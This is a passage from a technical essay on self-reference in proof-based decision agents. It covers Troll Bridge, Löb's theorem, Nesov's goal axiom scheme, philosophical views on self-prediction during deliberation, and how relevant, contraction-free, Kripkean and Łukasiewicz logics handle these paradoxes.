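T can formalize these steps, so it proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. The agent therefore does not cross, certain that the bridge would blow up if it did, even though the bridge is safe if T is consistent.

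An agent that acts only on proofs can reasonably decide not to cross, because it can't prove that T is consistent. *Troll Bridge* objects to the agent's certainty. The agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. A reader replied that this reasoning seems sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is good, and therefore proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. The answer in the discussion was that a chess player can't dismiss a move as insane before working out what it leads to. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

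When the agent reasons with probabilities, the mistake affects the decision itself. Suppose the agent crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying, and otherwise maximises its expected payoff, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses under the first rule. The agent stays even when it considers inconsistency so unlikely that one would expect it to cross. If it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would expect −10 from crossing, so it could cross only under the first rule, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem again, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never weighs the risk. It would stay even if the payoff from an explosion were −0.000001.

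Experience may not help either. *Troll Bridge* reports that an agent based on logical induction can cross for a long time, receiving 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof. In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as a random experiment.

The agent's own argument is enough to keep it from crossing, so the troll hardly ever has to do anything. One could still blame the troll for punishing a way of reasoning and not just an action, and *Troll Bridge* allows that the problem may simply be too hard. The chicken rule removes one kind of circular argument against an action but allows another. Dropping the rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are a much more common problem than punishment for a way of reasoning.

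### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

Some philosophers believe that an agent shouldn't predict its choice while deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision-maker should assign no probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Isaac Levi developed the idea under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, an agent that knows what it will do has finished deliberating, and an agent that rules out an option no longer has that option. The chicken rule keeps the agent ignorant of its choice by preventing T from proving anything about A, whereas Levi and Spohn think such ignorance is part of what it means to choose.

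White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates the argument with someone who is deciding whether to get up and thinks they will probably stay in bed. If they treat this as a reason to get up and it persuades them, staying in bed is no longer likely, so the reason is gone. Treating the prediction as a reason to stay in bed doesn't make sense either, because it is up to them whether it comes true. White accepts the argument but leaves open Levi's stronger claim that a deliberating agent cannot have such probabilities at all. Leaving it open seems right, because an agent can have a probability that is useless as a reason.

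Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives the ban from a more general principle. An agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option but not to the act of choosing it. For example, "the $10 bill is worth more" is an acceptable reason for taking the $10, while "I am going to choose the $10" is not. Gaifman compares a violation to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", whose truth value would depend on itself. The principle has an exception for choices that send a message to someone else, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that the friend will know you chose to come.

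In one of Gaifman's paradoxes, Eve's friend Clive asks her for a $1,000 loan and promises to return it with $500 interest. Eve values lending at 13 if Clive keeps his promise, 7 if he returns only the $1,000, and −16 if the money is lost. She values not lending at 0. Cassandra, who has a good record of predicting people's behaviour, warns Eve against the loan but says she will make it anyway. Eve averages her probabilities with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra's more weight the better Cassandra's record is.

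| | Full repayment | No interest | Money lost | Expected value of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve alone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8.90 |
| Cassandra alone | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −3.30 |
| Cassandra has weight 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| Cassandra has weight 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Eve will regret whichever choice she makes. Cassandra's weight starts at 0.8, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would falsify the prediction that Eve will lend, and Cassandra's weight would fall to 0.7, which would make lending better. If Eve lends, the prediction comes true, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and Eve should have refused.

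Gaifman argues that Eve should ignore the prediction about herself while she deliberates, and should refuse. Afterwards, she may count the prediction for or against Cassandra. One could object that Eve is then ignoring evidence she will use a moment later. Gaifman answers that Eve cannot use an expert's advice to guide a choice and at the same time use that choice to assess the expert. Her choice affects what she knows about Cassandra's reliability, but not the reliability itself.

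The principle also counts against some arguments for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gaifman rejects the argument "We are both rational, so we will choose alike, so I should cooperate" because it refers to one's own choosing. Similarity alone isn't enough either, because two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land independently. Gaifman does allow an agent to rely on other facts that show the players' actions are correlated. The definitions of Nisan's agents seem to be such facts, since they imply that both agents act alike, and neither agent has to estimate its own choice first.

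### Rebels who know the prediction

Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* argues that if agents are free to choose, we can't always predict what they will do, even with full information about them and even if they don't decide at random. This claim is weaker than Levi's because it allows that predictions may often succeed, but stronger because it applies to other people's predictions as well as the agent's own. In Askell's example, a machine predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy. Bob, a rebel, does anything the machine gives a probability below 50% and avoids anything it gives 50% or more. The machine predicts Bob well until researchers show him its prediction.

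Three assumptions conflict here: that some process predicts every process correctly, that some process always defies the prediction it receives, and that someone can connect the two. In the earlier notation, Bob satisfies P(A=1) → A=2 and P(A=2) → A=1, where P is the machine's prediction. If the machine were also infallible about both actions, Bob's doing 1 would imply that he does 2, and his doing 2 would imply that he does 1. Askell concludes that the machine must sometimes fail, and finds this unsurprising when a prediction influences the event it predicts. Nisan's agent avoids the contradiction because PA makes no prediction about the agent.

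The decision theorist James Joyce is more permissive and thinks that agents may assign probabilities to their own options, because these probabilities do no harm. In his view, an action's expected value depends on how probable various outcomes are if the agent takes it, not on how probable it is that the agent will take it. Askell replies that this isn't so for someone like Bob, who enjoys defying predictions. If Bob likes to surprise himself, his belief about what he will do affects what he would enjoy, and it doesn't seem fallacious for him to take this into account.

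This is a good objection to the claim that predictions of one's own choice can never be reasons. Gaifman could apply the exception for messages to a Bob who wants to embarrass the researchers, but not to a Bob who only wants to surprise himself. Gaifman says that someone who sends signals to themselves is best thought of as two people, but this redescribes Bob's preference without showing that it is irrational. The example also supports part of Spohn's argument. Bob makes a prediction about himself wrong by acting on it, so he has no correct prediction on which to base a stable decision.

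### Managing one's future self

Ordinary life seems to require self-prediction. In one of White's cases, you want to call your mother on Mother's Day, and it would be best to call and be kind. But you know from experience that once you are on the phone you will probably say something cruel. An email would disappoint her, but less than a cruel remark would. White thinks you should arguably send the email, a decision that depends on predicting your own voluntary behaviour.

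White points out that Spohn and Levi's argument concerns only the choice you are making now, whether to call, so it doesn't forbid predicting what you will say. Levi emphasises the same restriction, and Gaifman's principle explicitly lets an agent refer to its future choices. The case therefore refutes only a wider ban, such as the one Berislav Marušić defends. According to Marušić, people who predict an action that is up to them treat it as if it were not, and so evade responsibility for it. White replies that you can admit a resolution made today probably won't hold and still accept full responsibility for what you say on the phone.

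A predicted failure doesn't always justify the next best thing. White describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre reasons that he will sooner or later reveal a secret a friend has told him, so he may as well do so now and impress some popular people. Someone whose doctor has prescribed a strict diet expects to abandon it soon and therefore eats the pizza today. Both choices can come out as right if we simply calculate expected value from the probabilities of future behaviour. White thinks that these two people are giving in to their faults, whereas the person who sends the email is trying to limit the damage. Pierre judged that he ought to keep the secret despite the advantages of telling it, and his prediction adds no new reason to tell. An agent may thus use a prediction to cope with a fault, but shouldn't use it to justify taking benefits that it ought to forgo.

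The chicken rule blocks more predictions than Levi's thesis does. Suppose that one of Nisan's agents decides first whether to call and later, by the same rule, what to say. If PA+1 is consistent, PA proves nothing about the later choice, so in general the agent can't prove what calling is worth. PA+2, which adds the axiom "PA+1 is consistent", proves that the later agent never has to defy a proof and so will choose the option worth more. An agent could therefore plan ahead by using a stronger theory for earlier decisions than for later ones. But like a parent that trusts only successors with weaker theories, it could plan only a limited number of decisions this way.

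## Does the trouble come from a truth-functional reading of "if"?

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem relies on a conditional, "if A=2 then U=0", that is true only because its first part is false. A comment under *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the trouble comes from using the "if" of logic where people need the "if" of "what would happen if". If that is the whole trouble, an agent with a better conditional could keep axioms about itself that classical logic rules out. Nesov's axiom scheme, mentioned briefly above, is a good test of this because its best-known refutation uses a conditional with a false first part.

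### A theory with its goal among its axioms

Nesov devised the scheme because an agent's proof search is indifferent to the agent's goals. An enemy could make the agent do anything by showing it a spurious proof in favour of a bad action. Since proofs can override the goal, Nesov put the goal into the axioms, so that S becomes a theorem if proving it would bring about the best possible outcome. For every sentence S and every value u, T has the axiom

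[(□S → U=u) and U≤u] → S

Nesov's agent does 1 if it finds a proof of the new symbol B, and 2 if it finds a proof of ¬B. Suppose doing 1 gives U=10, doing 2 gives U=5, and T proves that U never exceeds 10. Then T proves □B → U=10. The scheme, with B for S and 10 for u, makes B a theorem, so the agent finds a proof of B and does 1.

The scheme derives payoffs from "T proves A=1", whereas the usual rule derives them from A=1 itself. If T proves A=2, then T refutes A=1, and in classical logic a refutable sentence implies any payoff. But T can't refute "T proves A=1", because T can't prove its own consistency. Nesov expected this to prevent the usual derivation of spurious payoffs.

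Nesov noted that the scheme needs a known maximum and also has difficulty with a coordination game due to Wei Dai, in which two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, have to choose different actions. If a separate new symbol steers each copy, there are two equally good solutions, and the axioms might produce both, and so a contradiction. If T can't predict what a proof of either symbol would lead to, the axioms might produce neither solution.

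### Armstrong's refutation

Armstrong's refutation, which puts a contradiction for S, goes as follows when written out line by line, with m for the maximum of U.

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [(□⊥ → U=m) and U≤m] → ⊥ | the scheme |
| 2 | U≤m | m is the maximum |
| 3 | (□⊥ → U=m) → ⊥ | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬□⊥ → (□⊥ → U=m) | a false first part makes a conditional true |
| 5 | ¬□⊥ → ⊥ | from 3 and 4 |
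| 6 | □⊥ | from 5, since ⊥ is false |
| 7 | □S, for every S | from 6, since ⊥ implies S |
| 8 | U=u → S, for every S and u | the scheme and 7 |
| 9 | S, for every S | from 8, if U has one of finitely many values |

Line 8 holds because, given □S, the conditional □S → U=u is equivalent to U=u, which implies U≤u. Nesov accepted the refutation and noticed another consequence of line 3. By that line, □⊥ → U=m is false, so U=m must be false. So T proves that the best outcome, which the axioms were meant to bring about, will not happen.

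The trouble can arise without a false first part, however. Suppose that U=u. Then □S → U=u is true because its second part is true. U≤u is also true, so the scheme gives S. This is line 8, reached without any of the lines before it. Nesov had already noted in his post that once T proves U=u, all the other axioms take effect at once, but he considered this fairly harmless because the best outcome would by then be certain. However, U must have some value, so T only has to prove which values are possible.

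### Repairs that nobody worked out

The discussion under Nesov's post produced three suggestions, all of them a sentence or two long.

Armstrong proposed replacing each axiom with a rule of inference. Once T has proved □S → U=u and U≤u, it may add S. This would block the backwards reasoning from the falsity of S in lines 5 and 6. Armstrong wasn't confident that this would work but guessed that deriving a contradiction would now require something like Löb's theorem.

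The trouble requires much less than a truth-functional reading of "if". In the example with B, the rule makes every sentence X a theorem. A proof of "B and X" gives a proof of B, so T proves □(B and X) → □B, and therefore □(B and X) → U=10. The rule then adds "B and X" to the theorems, and X follows. Nesov's own example is therefore trivial under both the rule and the original scheme. This happens because a sentence qualifies for the scheme by what its proof would cause, and a qualifying sentence still qualifies after "and X" is added to it, even if X is false.

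Another reader asked whether it would help to restrict the scheme to new symbols like B, and got no answer. The restriction excludes both ⊥ and "B and X". The theory is then consistent, since all its axioms are true if we count B as true, but it is useless. T proves that U is 5 or 10. In either case □B → U=u is true for the actual value u, so T proves B. This argument doesn't depend on which action yields which payoff, so if we exchange the payoffs, T still proves B and the agent takes the 5. Fixing u at 10 doesn't help, because the agent does 2 only if it finds a proof of ¬B, and the theory has no such proof, since its axioms are all true when B is true. If we let the scheme apply to ¬B as well, with u unrestricted, T proves both B and ¬B.

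The remaining suggestion was to use a different conditional. Nesov complained that one can pull on an implication from the wrong end, and Armstrong answered that this seemed "textbook of what relevance logics were designed for". A relevant conditional invalidates line 4 and the shorter argument from U=u. It doesn't affect the argument with "B and X", which assumes only that a conjunction implies its parts and that one can chain conditionals. A theory with both a relevant conditional and the restriction to new symbols would avoid all these arguments, but nobody in the discussion tried to build one.

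### Conditionals that require a connection

The material conditional makes every sentence of these two forms a theorem:

- φ → (ψ → φ)
- ¬φ → (φ → ψ)

Logicians call them paradoxes of material implication. The argument from U=u uses the first, and Armstrong's line 4 uses the second. *The Logic Notes* traces them to proofs that "discharge" an assumption without having used it. For example, someone who knows that ravens are black can assume that it is raining, repeat that ravens are black, and conclude that if it is raining, ravens are black, without ever using the assumption about rain. In a relevant logic, one may conclude φ → ψ only if one used φ to obtain ψ.

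Relevance is harder to define than to axiomatize. A common requirement is that the two sides of a conditional share a basic sentence. *If you can't be right at least be relevant*, an introduction for people interested in decision theory, points out that this isn't enough. "If p or q, and not q, then p" meets the requirement, but relevant logics have to reject it because it lets a contradiction imply everything. Given both q and "not q", q gives "p or q", which together with "not q" gives p, whatever p is.

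The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* presents a semantics by Richard Routley and Robert Meyer. It uses a set of worlds, some of them impossible, and a relation R among three worlds. The conditional φ → ψ is true at world a if, for all worlds b and c with Rabc, ψ is true at c whenever φ is true at b. One can think of a as a channel that carries information from b to c. Neither the falsity of φ at a nor the truth of ψ at a is enough to make φ → ψ true at a, because φ may still be true at b while ψ is false at c.

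Relevant logics usually keep modus ponens, the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, but they lose the deduction theorem, which says that if ψ can be derived from the assumption φ, then φ → ψ is a theorem. To prove that an action implies a certain payoff, an agent that assumes the action and derives the payoff would also have to show that the derivation used the assumption.

*Adaptive logics the best of both worlds* discusses limiting this drawback by applying relevant logic only to the suspect assumption "A=1" and classical logic to everything else. In a more flexible version, the agent reasons classically until it meets a contradiction, then withdraws the conclusions that depended on the premises it blames. But no program can determine in general which conclusions will never have to be withdrawn. According to the post, these logics probably won't solve the problems of agents that reason about themselves,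 and probabilities are more promising.

### Curry's paradox

In 1942, Haskell Curry published a paradox that needs neither negation nor a conditional with a false first part. *Curry's Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017) gives a version in which k is the sentence "if k is true, then all numbers are prime". Suppose that k is true. Then, as k says, if k is true, all numbers are prime. Since k is true by supposition, all numbers are prime. We have shown that if k is true, all numbers are prime. But this is k itself, so k is true, and therefore all numbers are prime.

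An agent with the trust axiom can produce the same argument with provability in place of truth. Let φ be any sentence, and let → be any conditional for which the steps below hold:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) (self-reference)
2. □ψ → ψ (trust)
3. □ψ → (□ψ → φ) (from 1 and 2)
4. □ψ → φ (contraction, from 3)
5. ψ (from 1 and 4)
6. □ψ (necessitation, from 5)
7. φ (detachment, from 4 and 6)

Contraction is the step from φ → (φ → ψ) to φ → ψ. It turns two uses of an assumption into one. In the informal argument, we twice used the supposition that k is true, first to get the conditional and then to derive its consequent.

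The seven lines above refute the trust axiom in every logic that has self-reference, necessitation, detachment and contraction, and can chain conditionals together. They don't use "not", so a weaker negation can't block them as it might block the Knower argument against trust. The philosopher Peter Geach pointed out in 1955 that Curry's paradox likewise survives any "queer sort of negation".

### Where Löb's proof uses an assumption twice

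Without the trust axiom, the agent still has to deal with Löb's theorem, and its proof uses contraction too. In the twelve-line proof above, the step is hidden in line 7, "from 5 and 6". Graham Priest separates it out in *Inference* (2021):

- □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) (line 5)
- □□ψ → (□ψ → □φ) (exchanging the two assumptions)
- □ψ → (□ψ → □φ) (positive introspection)
- □ψ → □φ (contraction)

The argument makes two uses of the assumption that T proves ψ. First, T proves □ψ → φ, because ψ is equivalent to that conditional. Second, T proves □ψ, because the proof of ψ can be checked in T. Together, these give a proof of φ.

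Logics differ in how often one may use an assumption:

| Logic | May an assumption go unused? | May one use it more than once? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical and intuitionistic logic | yes | yes |
| The relevant logic R | no | yes |
| Affine logic | yes | no |
| Linear logic | no | no |

An assumption used twice is certainly relevant, so relevance gives no reason to exclude contraction, and R includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* lists R among the logics that can remain nontrivial with a sentence equivalent to its own negation but become trivial with a sentence like k. If T is based on R and □ satisfies the four premises of Löb's theorem, the theorem still applies to T. An agent that switches to R can therefore avoid Armstrong's line 4 and the usual spurious payoffs, but it still can't have the trust axiom.

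The "if" of "what would happen if" has the same problem. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) summarizes the standard accounts, in which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis evaluate a conditional by looking at the closest possible worlds where its first part is true. Such a conditional isn't truth-functional, and a false first part doesn't make it true, but it obeys contraction. Suppose that "if φ, then if φ then ψ" is true. Then "if φ then ψ" is true at the closest φ-world. The closest φ-world to that world is that world itself, so ψ is true there, which makes "if φ then ψ" true at the world we started from. If the agent states both the trust axiom and the self-referential sentence with this conditional, the seven lines still follow.

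### Intuitionistic and minimal logic

Intuitionistic logic also has a conditional that isn't truth-functional. In it, φ → ψ means, roughly, that one has a method for turning any proof of φ into a proof of ψ. Such a method may use the proof it is given twice, so contraction holds, or ignore it, so φ → (ψ → φ) holds too. The short argument from U=u against Nesov's scheme is therefore valid in intuitionistic logic. So are the seven-line argument against trust and the proof of Löb's theorem. None of these arguments assumes "φ or not φ".

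The theorem also has a constructive form. According to *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026), there is a computable function that turns a proof of □φ → φ into a proof of φ, and one can read this function off a formal derivation instead of constructing it by hand. Weaver's system for agents needed intuitionistic logic, but it also had to leave out As(φ) → φ, its counterpart of trust.

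Minimal logic is weaker still, because a contradiction in it doesn't imply every sentence. *Minimal intuitionistic logic as a setting for logical counterfactuals* proposes it for agents that consider actions they won't take. When a reader asked for a version of the five-and-ten failure in this logic, the author adapted a formal argument to the post's "5-equals-10 problem".

Trouble is likely even in minimal logic, because in arithmetic a refuted sentence implies 0=1, and multiplying both sides by U gives 0=U. So if T proves that A is not 2, it also proves "if A=2 then U=0", as in classical logic. Minimal logic also has contraction and detachment, so it doesn't avoid Löb's theorem either.

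### What one loses without contraction

Giving up contraction removes some paradoxes. *Curry's paradox in contractionless constructive logic* (1996) proves that a version of David Nelson's constructive logic without contraction can consistently include the naive principle that every condition defines a set. With contraction, the set of all things that belong to themselves only if all numbers are prime would make every statement provable in the theory.

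The results for provability are less encouraging. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (Beklemishev and Shamkanov, 2016) shows that Gödel's argument needs contraction only for sentences of the form □φ. The paper also reports that one version of Peano arithmetic based on affine logic has contraction for these sentences, though not in general. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to this arithmetic, so an agent would not avoid the theorem by adopting it.

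Beklemishev and Shamkanov do construct a system in which the argument fails. It has no contraction, even for □φ, but □ satisfies distribution, necessitation and positive introspection, and there are fixed points for sentences that refer to themselves inside □. The system has infinitely many inequivalent Gödel sentences, whereas in classical provability logic they are all equivalent. They call it a toy example, since it is a modal logic with added fixed points and no arithmetic, so an agent couldn't use it to reason about programs.

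It isn't clear how much arithmetic could still be proved without contraction. Priest says logicians have hardly investigated such arithmetics, and suspects that many standard results about numbers would be unprovable in them. Zach Weber, replying in a letter to *Inference*, agrees that such an arithmetic would prove less and that the difficulties may be insurmountable. Some useful consequences of Löb's theorem might also be lost, because the proof that two FairBots cooperate uses the same contraction step.

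Reasoning also becomes more awkward. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many of these logics have two kinds of "and". With one kind, "φ and φ" is stronger than φ, because it makes the assumption φ available twice. With the other, "φ and φ" is equivalent to φ, but one can't use both halves of a conjunction in the same argument. *Tower-Complete Problems in Contraction-Free Substructural Logics* (2022) notes that most logics of this family lack the deduction theorem, and that for some it is much harder to decide whether a formula follows from given premises than whether it is a theorem. An agent that reasons from a description of its world faces the harder problem.

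Linear logic restricts using a premise more than once, which suits some aspects of choice. For example, "$1 → candy" can mean that one gives up a dollar for the candy, so the same dollar can't also buy gum. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* treats the five-and-ten problem, a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, in this way. Taking either bill uses up the starting situation, so a proof can include taking the $5 or the $10 but not both.

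The model makes an exception for facts about the agent's source code, which behave classically and can be used any number of times. A reader pointed out that this exception matters in Newcomb's problem, where "my program outputs 1" has to explain both what the predictor expects and what the agent does. An agent that could use the fact only once would miss the connection. The same reader couldn't see what linear logic then contributed, since the protection against spurious proofs seemed the same as in earlier work. The author replied that the model handles multi-step decisions more elegantly and needs no infinite proof search.

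One could keep contraction and give up detachment. Priest prefers this, in an arithmetic that tolerates contradictions and proves every instance of trust. He argues that such an arithmetic loses no truths, but Weber objects that this argument relies on detachment. An agent would have a more practical problem, because it could prove both "if I do 1, I get 10" and "I do 1" without being entitled to conclude from these that it gets 10.

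Removing contraction from the list of axioms is not always enough either. The encyclopedia's notes mention RWX, a relevant logic without contraction that Curry's paradox still makes trivial. A logic may also contain a second conditional that obeys contraction even though its main one doesn't. In Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, φ → (φ → ψ) does not imply φ → ψ. But if we define φ ⇒ ψ as φ → (φ → ψ), the new conditional obeys both contraction and detachment. In this logic, a sentence κ can be equivalent to κ → π, where π is any falsehood, without making π provable, but if κ is equivalent to κ ⇒ π, one can prove π.

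## Do truth-value gaps or degrees of truth allow infallible self-prediction?

Łukasiewicz's logic changes more than the conditional, because it also lets a sentence be neither true nor false. This might rescue the infallibility axiom, which classical logic rules out for some agents. Take a contrary agent, which does 1 exactly when it does not predict that it will do 1:

- Infallibility: P(A=1) ↔ A=1
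- Contrariness: A=1 ↔ ¬P(A=1)

Suppose the agent predicts that it will do 1. Then it does 1 by infallibility, so by contrariness it does not predict this, a contradiction. So the agent does not predict that it will do 1. But then it does 1 by contrariness, so by infallibility it predicts this, which is again a contradiction.

The argument doesn't assume "φ or not φ", so intuitionistic logic doesn't block it. Caie makes the same point about the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", in *Paradox and Belief* (2011). The argument doesn't need the diagonal lemma either, since the agent's program supplies the self-reference.

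If P is □, provability in T, the contradiction disappears. Contrariness then describes the earlier program, which does 1 even though T, if consistent, can't prove that it will. Infallibility is false of this program because an infallible P matches the truth by definition, but T can fail to prove a truth.

A predictor that is infallible about every sentence satisfies P(φ) ↔ φ for all φ, which makes P a truth predicate. Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent classical T has a formula with this property. Requiring infallibility for as many sentences as consistency allows leaves open which sentences those are, as Halbach and Rossi show using a 1992 result of Vann McGee's. Let φ be any sentence that T doesn't refute, such as "the closed box contains a million". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ with γ ↔ (P(γ) ↔ φ). Infallibility about γ is then equivalent to φ, so an agent could consistently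 "prove" that the box contains a million by choosing to be infallible about γ.

Predicting only later actions doesn't help an agent that acts forever. Suppose that every day it does 1 exactly when it predicts 1 for none of the following days. If it did 1 on some day, it would do 1 on no later day. But then it would have no 1s to predict on the next day either, so it would do 1 that day, which is a contradiction. It therefore never does 1. But then it would predict no later 1s on the first day and so do 1 that day, which is also a contradiction. Albert Visser and Stephen Yablo independently found versions of this paradox.

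### Sentences without a value

In 1975 Saul Kripke proposed a theory of truth in which some sentences have no truth value. It uses Stephen Cole Kleene's "strong" tables, where ½ marks a missing value. The value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ, so it is ½ if φ has ½. For the other connectives:

| φ | ψ | φ and ψ | φ or ψ | φ → ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
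| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A compound sentence has the value 1 or 0 only if filling in the missing values of its parts could not change that value. For example, "φ or ψ" is true whenever φ is true, whatever value ψ is given.

Kripke's construction gives P its values in stages. Sentences without P, such as those of arithmetic, have their ordinary values from the start. At stage 0, P(φ) has no value for any φ. At each later stage, P(φ) takes the value that φ had at the previous stage, and the tables then give the values of compound sentences. For the contrary agent, let "A=1" abbreviate ¬P(A=1).

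| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2+2=4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P(2+2=4) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P(P(2+2=4)) | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| P(A=1) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| A=1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The construction continues past all the finite stages because some sentences about infinitely many others get a value only after those stages. A sentence that has received 1 or 0 keeps it, so the process eventually reaches a stage after which no more sentences gain a value. At that stage, for every φ, P(φ) and φ either have the same value or both lack one. "A=1" and "P(A=1)" both lack one.

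Kripke called a sentence grounded if it gets a value in this way. *On abstract F-systems* (2020) describes a similar process on a graph with arrows from each sentence to the sentences it is about. Sentences without outgoing arrows get values first, and values then spread backward along the arrows. "A=1" and "P(A=1)" point only to each other, so no value reaches them.

An obedient agent, for which "A=1" is short for P(A=1), also gets no value. Its sentence is a "truth-teller", like "this sentence is true". *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) explains that truth-tellers are ungrounded but not paradoxical. We can stipulate at stage 0 either that the agent does 1 or that it doesn't, and either choice survives all later stages. No such stipulation works for the contrary agent. Provability behaves differently here too, because the obedient three-line program does 1 by Löb's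 theorem.

With the gap, neither infallibility nor contrariness is true as an axiom, because in the Kleene tables a biconditional between two sentences with value ½ also has value ½. In their place, the agent is left with a pair of rules that let it infer P(φ) from φ and φ from P(φ). The tables also make "the agent does 1" neither true nor false for an agent that does 1 whether or not it predicts 1, although such an agent plainly does 1.

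Caie describes a variant, supervaluation, that handles this second case. It makes a compound sentence true if the sentence would be true under every way of filling in the missing values with 1 and 0. "P(A=1) or not P(A=1)" is true even when neither half has a value. All theorems of classical logic remain true, though reasoning by cases is no longer valid. But for the contrary agent, P(A=1) ↔ A=1 amounts to P(A=1) ↔ ¬P(A=1), which is false whether P(A=1) is assigned 1 or 0, so supervaluation makes the infallibility axiom false.

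### Degrees of truth

Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic does make both axioms true. A sentence can have any real number from 0 to 1 as its value. As before, "not" subtracts the value from 1, "and" takes the minimum, and "or" takes the maximum, but the conditional is different. If φ has value a and ψ has value b, then φ → ψ has value 1 when a is at most b, and 1 − a + b otherwise. So φ ↔ ψ has value 1 exactly when φ and ψ have the same value.

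Let v be the value of "A=1". Infallibility requires P(A=1) to also have the value v, and contrariness requires v = 1 − v. The only solution is v = ½, which gives both axioms the value 1.

More complicated agents also have solutions, because all the connectives are continuous, meaning that a small change in the values of a sentence's parts makes only a small change in the value of the sentence. Suppose a sentence must have the value f(v) if it has the value v, where f is continuous. Then f(v) is at least v when v is 0 and at most v when v is 1, so f(v) must equal v for some v from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of sentences that refer to each other. If 0 and 1 are the only values, there may be no solution, since 1 − v, for example, never equals v.

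Three values are not enough for every such sentence. The sentence κ from the end of the previous section has to be equivalent to κ → (κ → π), where π is false. If κ has value v, then κ → π has value 1 − v, and κ → (κ → π) has value min(1, 2 − 2v). The two sides must have the same value, and the only solution is v = ⅔, which is not one of the three values 0, ½ and 1. With n conditionals in a row, the solution is n/(n+1), so no finite set of values covers all cases.

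### Where degrees of truth fail

Continuity excludes some agents that are easy to describe. Suppose an agent does 1 unless it is completely true that it predicts 1. If v is 1, the rule makes "A=1" false, and if v is less than 1, the rule makes it true, so no value of v works. Łukasiewicz's connectives can't express "completely true" because they are continuous, and the truth value of "completely true" jumps from 0 to 1 when v reaches 1.

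Quantifiers can express that a sentence φ has the value 1. The logic has a second, stronger "and". If φ has the value v, then "φ and φ" has the value 2v − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Each further copy of φ lowers the value by another 1 − v until it reaches 0. If φ has the value 0.9, ten copies joined in this way have the value 0. "Every conjunction of copies of φ is true" therefore has the value 1 if φ does, and otherwise 0.

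Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, shows that Peano arithmetic in this logic collapses into classical Peano arithmetic, so every sentence of pure arithmetic is fully true or fully false. One can add a truth predicate with P(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ, but the resulting theory is ω-inconsistent. Clemens (2008), in *Minutes*, sets out the construction behind the proof, which uses a sentence r equivalent to "not all of 'r and r', 'r and r and r', and so on, are true", where the "and" joining the r's is strong conjunction.

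If r had a value below 1, some repetition would have the value 0, which would give r the value 1. So r must have the value 1, and so must every repetition of ordinary finite length. But r is true only if some repetition is not true. A model can satisfy this condition if it contains extra "infinite" numbers and a repetition of infinite length is not true in it. No model exists with only the ordinary numbers.

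This becomes a contradiction if the agent adds the natural axioms that its prediction of "φ and ψ" depends on its predictions of φ and ψ in the usual way, and that mathematical induction applies to sentences about its predictions. Since r has the value 1, adding one more copy of r never lowers the prediction's value. By induction, the prediction has the value 1 for every number of repetitions, including infinite ones, so r is false, contradicting its value of 1. Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson studied these limits in *The Liar Paradox and Fuzzy Logic* (2000). Set theory has a similar limit. According to *On arithmetic in the Cantor-Łukasiewicz fuzzy set theory* (2005), this logic can consistently let every condition define a set, but not if one also assumes natural numbers with a simple form of induction.

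Halbach and Rossi warn that a consistency proof alone doesn't show that a theory avoids paradox, because the theory may rule out the ordinary numbers as a model. This warning applies to Restall's theory. An agent that held it would believe that some repetition of r fails, even though it could confirm each one it checked.

### Indeterminate beliefs

A missing or intermediate truth value needs an interpretation to describe an agent. Caie argues that it can be indeterminate whether a rational agent believes something. The argument starts from paradoxes in which plausible principles of rationality contradict each other in classical logic.

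For example, let b be the sentence "I do not believe b", and consider someone who has consistent beliefs and always notices what they do and don't believe. If they believe b, they notice this and conclude that b is false, so their beliefs are inconsistent. If they don't believe b, they notice that and see that b is true, so they believe it. This person can satisfy the principles, but only if it is indeterminate whether they believe b.

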